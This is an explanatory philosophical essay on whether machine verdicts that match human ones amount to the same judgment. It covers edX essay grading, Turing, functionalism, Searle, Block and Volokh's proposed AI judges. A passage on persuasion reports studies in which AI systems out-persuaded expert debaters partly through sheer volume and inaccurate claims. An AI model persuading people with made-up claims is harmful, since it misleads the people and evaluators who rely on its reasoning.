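# Does equal performance make human and machine judgment the same?

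## The argument from equal output and the three conclusions drawn from it

Automated judgment is the use of machines to reach verdicts that people have traditionally reached, such as the grade of an essay, the credibility of a report or the outcome of a legal case. When a machine does this as well as a person, some people conclude that its judgment is not essentially different from the person's. Others reply that judging requires understanding, or someone who can be held accountable for the verdict. The disagreement belongs partly to the philosophy of mind, because it depends on what judging is, and partly to ethics and law, because many verdicts bind the people they concern.

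Essay grading is one example. In April 2013 edX, an online-course venture of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced software that could grade student essays. As the philosopher Joshua Schulz describes it in *Machine Grading and Moral Learning* (2014), the software's output is a prediction of the score a human grader would give. A professor first marks a batch of essays by hand. The software then builds a statistical model from those marks and from a rubric that ties scores to countable features of a text, such as whether certain words or phrases occur in it. It attaches a confidence value to each prediction, and the professor can re-grade some of the essays to correct the model.

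Anant Agarwal, the president of edX, told the New York Times that the quality of the grading was "similar to the variation you find from instructor to instructor". In a fuller quotation that Higher Ed Dive reprinted, he also said that the technology had a long way to go but was already good enough. Its makers presented it as a help to professors with very large classes and denied that they meant to replace anyone. One of them, Paruchuri, told The Daily Free Press that it did not suit some subjects, such as the humanities. edX therefore made a much weaker claim than the one Schulz set out to refute.

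Two instructors who mark the same pile of essays will disagree somewhat. Agarwal claims that the machine's marks differ from one instructor's by about as much as a second instructor's would. If so, someone who saw only the marks could take the machine for another instructor. Testing this requires at least two instructors per pile. Reilly, Stafford and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the Validity and Applicability of Automated Essay Scoring*, studied the first two courses to use the software, one in pharmacy and one in philosophy, but in each course they compared it with a single instructor, whose marks had also trained it. They found that the scores were often close but that some differences were too large to put down to chance. The study measured how well the software imitated the instructor who trained it, so it did not test Agarwal's claim.

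### The argument in steps

Suppose all the same that Agarwal was right. Applied to grading, the argument from equal output then runs as follows.

1. On the same essays, the machine's grades are as good as the professor's.
2. Good grades are all that anyone needs from this task.
3. So the machine can replace the professor for this task without loss (the *substitution claim*).
4. Two graders whose grades are equally good are doing the same kind of thing.
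5. So the machine's judgment and the professor's do not differ in kind (the *sameness claim*).
6. Anyone or anything that grades equally well is equally entitled to give the grade that counts.
7. So the machine is as entitled as the professor to make the binding decision (the *authority claim*).

The first step of the argument is that two judges give equally good verdicts on the same cases, whatever goes on inside them. This can be called *output equivalence*, and it is the only step that comparing grades could confirm. People persuaded by the argument often move from output equivalence to whichever conclusion they want, without noticing that each of the three conclusions needs a further premise and that these premises concern quite different matters.

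The substitution claim is missing a premise about purpose. Schulz grants that machines may as well dig tunnels and wash dishes, "for the purposes with which we're concerned", even if some virtue that went with the manual work disappears. Whether machines may as well grade essays too depends on what the grading is for. If a scholarship committee needs a rough ranking of two thousand applicants, accurate scores may be all it needs. But Agarwal praised the software for its instant feedback, which would let students rewrite an essay until it passed. A tool for improving students' writing has to do more than score it correctly. A defender of substitution therefore has to make the case separately for each job.

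The authority claim needs the premise that whoever judges equally well is entitled to the same authority, which looks doubtful even among people. A professor's colleague may grade exactly as well as he does, yet she isn't entitled to enter grades for his students. A retired judge may be wiser than the one on the bench and still cannot sentence anybody. A defender of the claim can answer that these are matters of appointment, and that equal skill should at least make the machine equally fit to be appointed. This premise is better, but it makes the substantial assumption that only the quality of verdicts bears on who should hold the power to give them.

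None of the three conclusions implies the other two. A dishwasher can replace a person at the sink without doing what the person did in any interesting sense, so substitution does not require sameness. The retired judge can still judge in the same way as a sitting judge but has no authority to decide a case. When election officials draw lots to break a tie, the result is binding even though no one has judged anything.

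### The Turing test and functionalism

People who defend the sameness claim usually rely on one of two ideas from the philosophy of mind. One is the test that the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In its usual form, which Dawson (2013) describes in *Mind Body World*, a judge converses by teletype with a human being and a computer program. Turing argued that if the judge cannot tell which is which, we must count the program as intelligent. Agarwal's remark follows the same reasoning, with marked essays in place of the conversation.

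Simple programs passed versions of this test early. PARRY, a simulation of a paranoid patient, kept running values for fear, anger and mistrust and used them to shape its replies. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype, and forty other psychiatrists who read the transcripts identified the simulation no better than chance. The best-known version of ELIZA, an older program, played a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what the user typed and fitting parts of the user's sentences into templates. Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, found it very hard to convince some users that they were not dealing with a person, and he concluded that the users themselves supplied most of the meaning they found in the conversation. Dawson concludes, as many cognitive scientists have, that the test is too easy to pass.

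The other idea is functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines as the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not on its internal constitution. Schulz explains it with a mousetrap, which needs bait, a trigger, something to hold the mice and something to kill them. A steel spring on balsa wood fills these four roles, and so does a baited ruler balanced on a bucket of water, though they share no materials. A functionalist thinks of minds the same way. If a belief is whatever plays a certain role, then silicon could play that role as well as neurons could, and insisting on neurons would be prejudice.

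Schulz then adds a cat, which has no bait or trigger. Because a good mouser also catches and kills mice, he says functionalists must allow that the cat has a claim to be called a mousetrap. This may be fair for mousetraps, but the argument skips a step when applied to minds. The spring and the ruler share an inner organisation, with four parts doing four jobs, while the cat only produces the same result. Functionalists about the mind care about exactly this difference, and they developed their theory partly to mark it.

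The view they were rejecting was behaviourism, on which having a desire or a pain is nothing more than being disposed to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, puts the contrast plainly: for a functionalist, a system might have all the input-output relations of someone who wants a thing and still not want it, because wanting also depends on internal states that stand in the right causal relations to one another. His illustration of a state defined by its role is a machine that sells Coke for a dime. In its first state a dime gets you a Coke, while a nickel gets you nothing and moves the machine to its second state. In the second state another nickel gets you a Coke, a dime gets you a Coke and a nickel back, and in either case the machine returns to the first state. The second state is simply whatever sits at that place in the pattern,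 be it a gear or a circuit. (Block adds that no functionalist believes a Coke machine wants anything. Real minds would need a vastly more complicated table.)

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* gives the standard argument for considering internal states as well as behaviour. We can easily imagine a perfect actor who behaves just as you do but has different mental states, or none. If such an actor is possible, behaviour does not determine what is in the mind. Functionalists accept this argument, so they can hardly treat matching grades as proof of matching judgment and remain consistent.

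To claim sameness, a functionalist needs *internal equivalence*, which means that two judges reach their verdicts through the same organisation of inner states. The fourth step in the argument above is a behaviourist premise because it goes straight from equal grades to the same kind of activity. Someone may defend that step as a behaviourist about judging, but that defence cannot rely on the much wider support for functionalism.

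The charge of chauvinism does not so easily support the argument from equal output either. According to Schulz, a functionalist accuses anyone who denies that the machine has a mind of "neural chauvinism", a phrase he credits to Block. Block uses the word "chauvinism" for theories that deny mental properties to systems that have them, and "liberalism" for the opposite mistake of attributing mental properties to systems that lack them. He argues that no version of functionalism avoids both. A critic who doubts the grading software because it is made of silicon is open to the charge of chauvinism, but a critic who doubts it because it works differently inside is applying the functionalist's own standard.

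### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists encountered the same gap when judging computer models of human thinking, and they introduced terms to describe it. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm and run on the same architecture, meaning the basic operations the algorithm is built from. Dawson credits the notion of strong equivalence to the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Dawson points out that because infinitely many algorithms can compute the same function, passing the Turing test is evidence only of weak equivalence, and two systems can both give the right answers even if one does so for the wrong reasons.

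An example from the same book shows how two devices that give the same answers can still be told apart. One device stores a table of distances between towns in Alberta. It can look up the 439 kilometres from Edmonton to Fort McMurray in a single step, but it needs a long calculation to work out the direction. The other stores a map, from which it reads the direction at once but has to measure the distance. Both may answer every question correctly, but their timing differs, and their intermediate steps and mistakes may differ too. Researchers look for signs of the algorithm in these differences. Even this evidence may not be enough. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical paper on the method, argues that evidence about people's performance cannot decide between rival models unless the states in the models correspond to states of the brain.

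A grading trial cannot establish even weak equivalence, which requires the same output for every possible input. Reilly and colleagues had instructors re-grade 206 machine-scored essays in one course and 128 in the other, all answers to a single assignment. Even perfect agreement on these essays would not show how the machine would grade essays outside the sample.

Defenders of the sameness claim are right to object that the opposing view can be too strict. If sameness required strong equivalence in full detail, two professors might fail the test against each other, since one may read for the thesis and then check the evidence while the other works through the rubric line by line. Nobody would conclude that only one of them is judging. So the inner organisation that matters must be coarser than the exact algorithm but finer than the bare output, and the functionalist has to explain where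 that level lies, which is a small-scale version of Block's dilemma.

Schulz sums up the defenders' attitude with the quip that most professors grade like robots anyway. Taken literally, this is a claim about how professors grade, which would be the right kind of premise for a functionalist. Evidence for it would have to come from watching professors grade, not from the grades alone.

### Equal essays and equal grades

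Schulz treats two different arguments as if settling one settled the other. In his main thought experiment, a literature professor who detests moustaches gives two essays on *Hamlet* the same mark, then learns that one author has a moustache. It would be plainly irrational to lower that author's mark. The functionalist argues that if a computer turns out to have written one of two equally good essays, it is likewise irrational to insist that a mind produced only one of them. This argument runs from equal essays to equal authors, but the edX case needs one that runs from equal grades to equal graders.

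The moustache story shows only that the professor should mark an essay without regard to who wrote it, so the mark is poor evidence about the author. We already knew, without seeing his grade, that the man with the moustache had a mind. Even if two essays deserve the same mark, concluding that the same kind of thing wrote them requires a premise about what it takes to write such an essay, and the professor's fairness does not provide one.

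The inference is even weaker for graders, because a grade contains so little information. The pharmacy assignment in the study by Reilly and colleagues was graded from 0 to 8, and a crude method can quite often pick the right one of nine numbers. Producing a coherent essay on *Hamlet* by a crude method is far harder, and someone might reasonably think that a program that wrote one had more going on inside than a program that scored it. Someone could just as reasonably deny that any mind is behind a machine-written essay and still be content to let a machine do the marking.

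Plagiarism complicates the idea of "the same essays" on which both inferences rely. Schulz grades a copied paper differently from an original one with identical text, because the copy does not represent the student's thinking. For him, the case to be graded includes where the words came from, but the edX software received only the words. Reilly and colleagues report that the instructors in the two courses noticed copied essays but could not give them a zero without upsetting the system's calibration. Whether machine and professor agree "on the same cases" therefore depends on how much of the situation we count as the case.

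### Verdict, act and capacity

The argument is appealing partly because the word "judgment" can mean three things. It can mean a *verdict*, such as a grade or ruling. It can mean someone's *act* of judging a particular person at a particular time. Or it can mean a *capacity*, as when we say that a doctor has good judgment and expect her to cope with patients unlike any she has seen.

"The machine's judgment is as good as the professor's" may be true of their verdicts, but a listener can easily hear it as a claim about their capacity to judge essays. Equal verdicts on one assignment, however accurate, are weak evidence of equal capacity. The edX software of 2013, for example, needed about a hundred answers graded by the instructor before it could score an assignment, and another hundred for each new assignment. The professor could set a new question and start marking straight away. This dependence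 on graded answers was a feature of the software of that time, not of machines in general.

The act of judging is distinct from both the verdict and the capacity to reach it. A spectator in the gallery may reach the same verdict as the jury, on the same evidence and for the same reasons, but his saying "guilty" convicts no one. Grading is also something a professor does to a student, with consequences for both, and Schulz's own objection is that it is a morally significant act no computer can perform. Output equivalence is by definition only about verdicts, while the authority claim is about acts. The sameness claim could be about acts or capacities, and its defenders seldom say which.

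"Essential" is no clearer. It may refer to a difference in kind, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates by comparing diamonds with mousetraps. A diamond is a carbon crystal with a certain lattice, so cubic zirconia, which looks much like it, would not be diamond even if it were just as hard and clear. But anything that catches mice is a mousetrap. Whether human and machine judgment differ in kind depends partly on whether judgment is more like diamond or more like a mousetrap, and functionalists and their critics disagree about that.

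But people also call a difference essential when it matters for the purpose at hand. A difference can be essential in either sense without being essential in the other. For someone who wants a sparkling stone at a low price, the difference in kind between diamond and zirconia hardly matters. Two human professors do not differ in kind, but if one of them returns essays after the final examination, that difference matters a great deal to the students. The sameness claim is that human and machine judgment do not differ in kind, whereas the substitution claim is only that they do not differ in a way that matters, and this second claim is incomplete until someone specifies whose purpose is in question. An employer comparing transcripts may not care who or what assigned the grades, so long as they are accurate, but a student who wants to know where her reading of *Hamlet* went wrong needs more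 than an accurate grade.

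## The case that only the output matters

The argument from equal output is easier to defend if it doesn't claim that the machine and the person do the same kind of thing. The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) defends this version in *Chief Justice Robots*. He imagines a program that writes judicial opinions as well as a human judge does, and argues that we should in principle accept it as a judge even if its opinions don't come from human judgment. He admits that such a program may turn out to be impossible.

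Volokh isn't concerned with whether the program is intelligent. If something diagnoses illnesses reliably enough, he says, we should use it, and we can call it intelligent or not as we like. He quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. So Volokh argues for the substitution claim and then for a version of the authority claim, and he doesn't need the sameness claim or the behaviourist premise it depends on.

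### Volokh's four principles

Volokh's first principle is to consider the output and not the method. The output must include written reasons as well as a ruling, because nobody can trust a program for its character or its oath. These reasons are much richer evidence than a list of marks, since a crude method will seldom produce twenty pages of coherent legal argument. They have to persuade the reader, but they need not describe how the program reached its result. Volokh argues that if a program's opinions respect the rules, it doesn't matter how it came to write them, even if, as critics say, a machine cannot truly follow rules or honour an oath.

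The second principle is to compare the program with the people who do the job now. Volokh calls this the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion". A self-driving car only has to drive as well as ordinary drivers, who are not very good. But the right comparison depends on the job. A company with billions at stake in a deal hires first-rate translators, so a program that replaces them must be as good as they are. A program considered for a seat on the Supreme Court must match the experienced appellate judges who would otherwise be candidates.

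For this comparison he proposes the Modified John Henry Test, named after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The test has five steps, and the number ten in them is only an example.

1. The testers recruit ten average performers from the group that the program might replace.
2. They give the program and the ten people the same ten tasks, such as ten passages to translate or ten cases to decide.
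3. If no objective measure exists, they pass all the work to a panel of ten experts, who do not know which contestant is the program.
4. The panel evaluates every contestant.
5. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. Cautious testers can require a large majority of the panel to agree on this.

In the legend, John Henry beats the drill and then dies of the effort. Volokh thinks his victory was practically pointless, because the railway could never have hired a team of John Henrys and had to choose between drills and ordinary workers.

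Volokh's test is much better than the trial of the edX software because it has ten people for comparison and a blind panel, but ten tasks are too few. Suppose a program is somewhat worse than the human average and has a 40 per cent chance of beating it on any given task. By luck, it will still win at least five tasks out of ten in more than a third of such tests. Setting more tasks solves this problem but does little about rare errors. Volokh worries that an AI judge might favour whichever side uses certain words, because those words happened to go with winning in past cases. A test is unlikely to reveal this unless the testers already suspect which words matter.

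The third principle is that the panel should use persuasion as its criterion. The best judge is the one whose opinions most often persuade the panel to agree with the result. Admiring an opinion isn't enough, since lawyers often call an argument persuasive without accepting its conclusion. Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness because experts disagree about what correctness requires, and some doubt that hard cases have a single right answer. Under his criterion, each panel member applies her own idea of a correct decision, and the testers don't have to settle whose idea is right.

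The program could also use persuasiveness to decide cases. He expects someone to build a program that writes persuasive briefs first, because businesses would pay for it. Turning it into a judge would then take little extra work. For each result *r* open to the court, the program writes the most persuasive opinion it can, *M(r)*. It estimates how persuasive that opinion would be to its audience, *P(M(r))*, and adopts the result with the highest score.

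Volokh makes an exception for questions of fact, because whether a witness lied does not depend on what a panel believes. To test fact-finding, he would show the contestants recorded testimony from cases in which the testers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later, and see who gets it right most often.

The fourth principle is to promote machines from drafting to deciding. A court might begin with a program that drafts opinions for a judge to edit. If judges almost never need to change the drafts, and the program also passes the test, Volokh sees no good reason to keep supervising it. Law firm partners likewise review an associate's briefs one by one until they trust her work in general, and then they make her a partner. If a machine judge keeps persuading you that its decisions are correct, he doubts you could sensibly reply that "you're still bad at judging."

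He accepts that American constitutions would need amending before a program could sit as an ordinary judge. Passing the test would therefore make the program fit for appointment without giving it any authority. That it would be fit for appointment is the more defensible of the two premises that could support the authority claim.

### Statistical rules and expert judgment

Volokh's program was hypothetical, but psychologists had been comparing experts with much simpler statistical methods for decades. The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistical method was at least as accurate as the expert in all but one of them, according to a later meta-analysis (Aegisdottir, 2006).

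Such studies compare two methods of prediction, which Grove and Meehl describe in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Both start from data about a person, such as test results, life history and an interviewer's ratings. In the informal method, a clinician thinks the data over and may discuss them with colleagues. The mechanical method puts the data through a fixed procedure, such as an equation that weights each item and adds up the results.

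The meta-analysis that Grove and colleagues published in 2000 covered 136 studies. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, where Grove and Meehl worked, 63 of them favoured the mechanical method, 65 found the two about equal and 8 favoured the clinicians. The mechanical method's average advantage was modest, at 0.07 without an interview and 0.2 with one, on a standardised scale where zero means no difference. The interview increased the equation's lead, even though personal insight might be expected to help the clinician most there. The clinicians' training and experience made no measurable difference. In the eight studies that favoured them, the only consistent feature was that they had received more data.

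Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, so this evidence doesn't show that rules beat experts. But Volokh asks only for a tie, particularly when the rule costs less.

Rules look less impressive in medical diagnosis, where *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found them rarely better than doctors' own judgment. Some rules missed fewer illnesses but cleared fewer people, and no rule did better on both. To say whether a rule or a doctor is better, we'd first have to decide how many false alarms we would accept to avoid one missed illness. Two judges can be equally accurate overall and still make opposite mistakes, so whether they are equally good may depend on which mistakes we think matter more.

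The substitution claim gets its best support where rules match experts, because predictions can be checked against outcomes without having to persuade anyone. But the rules replace only part of the expert's work. An interviewer's ratings, for example, are human judgments that someone must make before an equation can use them. The same evidence weakens the sameness claim, which Volokh wisely leaves out. An equation that adds up weighted scores predicts as well as a psychiatrist, yet hardly anyone thinks it does what she does when she thinks about a patient.

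### Disagreement between judges

No later event shows how many years a defendant should have received, but we can still ask whether different judges would have given him the same sentence. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, collect evidence that they often would not. Noise is their term for unwanted variation in judgments, as when two judges in the same courthouse sentence people differently for the same crime, or one judge is harsher in the morning than in the afternoon. Bias is the average error. A bathroom scale is biased if it always reads a kilo too high, and noisy if its reading changes every time you step on it. Researchers can measure noise in sentencing without knowing the correct sentence, just as you can tell that a scale is noisy without knowing your true weight.

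The best-known evidence is a 1981 study of 208 American federal judges, who chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. Kahneman (2021) reports in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* that the sentences chosen by two randomly picked judges differed by more than three and a half years on average. All the judges favoured prison in only three of the cases, according to a University of Chicago podcast.

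These judges were reading short descriptions and had nothing at stake, so some of the disagreement may have been carelessness. Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett addressed this problem in a study published in December 2025, which the Cambridge Institute of Criminology describes. Candidates in Poland's judicial examination spend six hours on a detailed case file and then sentence the offender, and their careers depend on the result. Among several hundred candidates who sentenced the same person, 54 per cent chose a suspended prison term, 30 per cent community service, 9 per cent immediate prison and 5 per cent a fine. In one burglary case the sentences ranged from probation to a year in prison. Examination candidates may vary more than experienced judges do, but the 1981 study also found large differences among sitting judges.

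Noise of this size helps Volokh's case because it lowers the standard that the machine has to meet. A defendant who insists on a human judge could get any one of a group who sentence very differently. But the noise also makes mere parity less attractive. If human judges' sentences differ by years, a program's sentence can be years away from any one judge's and still pass for another judge's. A program as arbitrary as the judges it replaced would have little advantage except its price, so defenders of machines would do better to show that machines are more consistent.

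Current evidence on the consistency of machine judgment is mixed. In work reported by Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial language models, in more than 800,000 queries, and found that the answers changed over time and differed between models. She argues that a person asked whether a tomato is a vegetable would probably give the same answer in six months. That may be true, but the sentencing studies suggest that people are less consistent on harder questions. A court could also prevent some of the change over time by keeping one version of one model. But where models disagree, the choice of model would settle many cases in advance.

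Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, made a more direct comparison. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 federal judges. It concerned an appeal in a war crimes case, and the versions differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Volokh would probably welcome this, since he cites evidence that judges' feelings about the parties often sway them in ways the law does not authorise. But an experiment of this kind shows what influences a decision, not how good the decision is, and this one used a single case. Posner himself doubts that machines will replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

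Someone might judge by consistency alone. Jack Kieffaber comes close to this in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Harvard Journal of Law and Public Policy, 2025). He imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a language model, Judge.AI, applies them. A citizen can describe what he plans to do and learn exactly how the model would rule if someone prosecuted him for it. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a law as written, have predictability as their only real aim and so must regard Judge.AI as a utopia. He says those who don't were never textualists.

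Kieffaber's article assumes that such a machine works and offers no evidence that one is possible. Chen's results give readers some reason to doubt that assumption. Predictability is also not enough by itself, because a machine that acquitted everyone would be perfectly predictable. Kieffaber avoids this problem by stipulating that Judge.AI interprets words with perfect accuracy. Anyone who wanted to install a real one would still have to find out whether its interpretations were correct, and Kieffaber, unlike Volokh, doesn't propose a way to do that.

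### Persuasion and correctness

Volokh's proposal works only if the panel tends to agree with opinions because they are right. In February 2019, just before his essay appeared, an IBM program debated Harish Natarajan, a former world championship finalist, and Volokh thought Natarajan won. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions.

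In this experiment, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a debater or an AI system that argued for the position, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more if they persuaded more. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

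The AI systems also replied almost instantly and wrote much more, at 294 words a message to the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human length and speed, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had since been coached. Across the conditions of the first two studies, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. Some of this may be reasonable, since more arguments give a listener more chances to hear a good one. But inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up.

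Volokh expects a panel of retired judges to resist manipulation because they have spent decades listening to advocates. They would also read written opinions at their own pace and could look up the precedents. We can learn little from the experiment about how much these advantages would protect them. Participants who knew more about the issue were somewhat harder for the AI to persuade, but its lead over human persuaders fell only from 7.0 points to 5.4. The effect on judges would probably be smaller, though it is unlikely to be zero.

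A panel of ten does not remove the difficulty. If the members' errors are independent, the average of their ratings varies only about a third as much as a single rating. But averaging does not reduce a weakness that all ten share, such as being impressed by a mass of detail.

This weakness would matter most when the panel compares the program with human judges to decide whether to appoint it. Suppose that an opinion's persuasiveness is the strength of the legal case for its result plus the writer's skill. When the program compares its own drafts for the two sides, its skill is roughly the same in both, so the stronger case should usually win. This is a merit of Volokh's design. The experiment made no such comparison, because each persuader argued for a position fixed in advance. But the program and the human judges may differ in skill, so the program could win the panel's comparison with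 weaker cases.

The same point answers Volokh's question about how you could call a judge bad when it keeps persuading you. You can't while you are persuaded, because being persuaded means thinking the judge is right. But the people who must decide whether to rely on the panel can say without contradiction that the program keeps persuading the panel and is still bad at judging. A panel member could say the same about opinions that persuaded her last year. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human persuaders' effect had faded even more.

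Volokh anticipates the worry that evaluators will have hidden biases and fall for fallacies, and replies that this is equally true when they choose human judges. We have to choose judges somehow, he argues, and without an objective measure the best we can do is pick evaluators we trust and see who persuades them. He grants that a program may win on predictions about a legal rule's effects because of the evaluators' own errors, but he still thinks the test is the best measure available.

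This is a good reply to anyone who demands infallible evaluators for machines alone. It is weaker against the evidence from persuasion, because it assumes that evaluators are about equally fallible with every candidate. That is probably close to true when all the candidates are human. Within each group of human persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, individual effects varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and no individual's estimated effect was as large as the AI average. When people are so evenly matched in persuasiveness, the better case has a fair chance of winning. A panel that chooses well enough between two people may therefore choose poorly between a person and a machine.

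Testers could reduce the problem by limiting the length of the opinions and having someone check every citation before the panel reads them. They could also borrow from Volokh's test for fact-finders, in which the testers know something the contestants do not. If they included a few opinions that misquote precedents, they would learn how often the panel agreed with those as well.

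## The case that judgment requires understanding

Volokh thinks we should ignore how a verdict was reached. Critics of machine judgment reply that a verdict is a judgment only if whoever reaches it understands the case, so a machine could match every one of a judge's rulings without judging anything. If they are right, the sameness claim is false, though the substitution claim could still be true for some tasks.

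The critics mean different things by understanding. Some mean knowing what the words are about. Others mean belonging to the community whose rules one applies, or caring whether the verdict is right.

### The Chinese Room and the plagiarised paper

The American philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument, the Chinese Room, in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in strings of symbols. He looks up their shapes in the rulebook and passes back the symbols it specifies. Unknown to him, he is answering questions in Chinese, and the rulebook is so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, even though he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the rulebook as a program would do nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough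 for understanding.

Schulz draws on this argument to distinguish original from derived meaning. A thought about rain has original meaning because it is about rain without anyone having to interpret it. The word "rain" has only derived meaning, which comes from people using it to express such thoughts. If a thousand monkeys at typewriters happened to produce one of Shakespeare's sonnets, the words would not express any thoughts. Schulz thinks the same would be true if a machine produced it.

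This is also why Schulz won't give a plagiarised paper the same grade as an identical original. He calls the copy a false sign. The student who submits it is like a mirror, which shows images but sees nothing. Schulz gives an F to a student who fails honestly, but he makes a plagiarist leave the course.

But the words of a plagiarised paper are meaningful, and whoever wrote them understood them. The problem is that the student presented them as evidence of her own thinking. A text's origin therefore matters when we read it to learn about its author, as an examiner does. It matters less to a man reading a court's ruling, who mostly wants to know whether he has to pay.

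Grading falls in between. As a measure of an essay's quality, a grade needs no more original meaning than a thermometer reading. But when a professor writes "I lost the thread here" in the margin, the student learns that a reader lost the thread. If a program that understood nothing printed the same comment, the comment would be a false sign in Schulz's sense, even if the paragraph was confusing.

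Defenders of machine understanding usually reply to Searle that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. The system consists of Searle, the rulebook, the symbols and any notes he keeps. In the room he does the work of a computer's processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

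This answer is weaker than it looks. The man may say in English that his favourite food is hamburgers, but when asked in Chinese he may follow the memorised rules and write "dumplings" without knowing that he has done so. The opinions expressed in Chinese needn't be his, so his failure to understand them is poor evidence that nothing in his head understands them. The systems reply doesn't establish that the system understands, but Searle needed to show that it doesn't. Much of his argument's appeal also comes from readers picturing a slim rulebook. A rulebook that could answer any question a Chinese speaker might ask would have to capture a vast amount about restaurants, weather and grief, which makes it harder to be sure what the system would lack.

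### Block's machine

Ned Block, whose criticisms of functionalism came up earlier, described a much simpler machine in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. It can hold a sensible conversation for, say, an hour. People can type only so many characters in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block supposes that programmers with unlimited time and patience list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and store the list in the machine. When you type an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When you respond, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence its replies display belongs to the programmers.

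We can imagine a grading machine whose memory holds every possible essay up to some length, each with the mark that a particular professor would give it. The machine would give the same mark as the professor on every essay within that limit, which is far more agreement than a trial on a few hundred essays could show.

Block's machine is a direct counterexample to the claim that equal performance makes two judgments the same. If two graders did the same kind of thing whenever their grades were equally good, finding an entry in a list would be the same kind of thing as weighing an argument about *Hamlet*. Searle's room leaves some doubt, because a complicated program might contain understanding that we fail to notice. There is very little doubt about Block's machine, because we know that all it does is search. A functionalist can agree that the machine and the professor do different things,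 because the machine's table has nothing like the professor's inner organisation.

The usual reply is that no such machine could exist, because its table would be too large. If an essay has 300 words and ten different words could sensibly come next at each point, there are 10^300 possible essays, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. But this is not enough to defend the claim that giving equally good verdicts is all there is to judging. A claim about what judging *is* has to hold in imaginary cases too, and nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a table that large.

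The reply works better for someone who claims only that, in practice, equal verdicts are good evidence of sameness. Since no device can store the whole table, any device that grades a wide range of new essays well must rely on features that many essays share, so its success is good evidence that it isn't a lookup table. We would still have to find out whether those features resemble the ones the professor considers.

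Block's machine is easy to build for small tasks. A multiple-choice test with ten questions and four options per question has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible answer sheets, and a cheap memory card could store the correct mark for each. So the narrower the range of cases, the less we learn from equal verdicts about how the machine reached them.

### Rules and forms of life

Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, ask whether a machine could follow a legal rule. In their story, the Chief Justice of the United States is badly injured in an ambush in London, and surgeons discover that he is a machine. The robot had graduated from Harvard Law School in 1979 and had written landmark decisions. Its makers gave it no politics and never interfered with its legal or moral development. Kerr and Mathen ask whether it matters that a machine produced the reasons in those decisions.

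They accept that an AI might be able to perform a judge's duties, but they doubt that it could follow rules the way we expect a judge to. This doubt comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a pupil learning to continue a series by adding 2. After reaching 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, convinced that he is going on as before. His answers fit everything his teacher has shown him if he took the instruction to mean "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". Giving him a second rule for interpreting the first wouldn't help, because he could misread that one too. On a common reading of Wittgenstein, 1002 is the correct next number because of a shared practice, in which people learn to go on in the same way and correct one another when they don't. Wittgenstein called the background to such practices a form of life.

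Judges have the pupil's problem whenever they apply a rule to a new case, as when they decide whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a wheelchair. In a passage that Volokh quotes, Kerr and Mathen argue that an AI, which has had no childhood or adolescence, lacks the history that everyone else in the legal system shares. They add that someone who follows a rule must attach normative weight to it, which means treating departures from the rule as mistakes, not just happening to conform to it.

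Volokh replies with two imaginary machine judges. Judge Hal's programmers gave it the rules of law and instructions for applying them and reconciling them when they conflict. Judge Robby, whose method Volokh made as unlike rule-following as he could, generates millions of possible opinions and screens them by comparing each with the binding precedents. If an expert panel finds Robby's opinions more persuasive than Hal's and the average human judge's, it has found Robby's decisions more consistent with the law than those of the judges who "really" follow it. Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal in that case. He says that if Hal does better, that is still because of its opinions.

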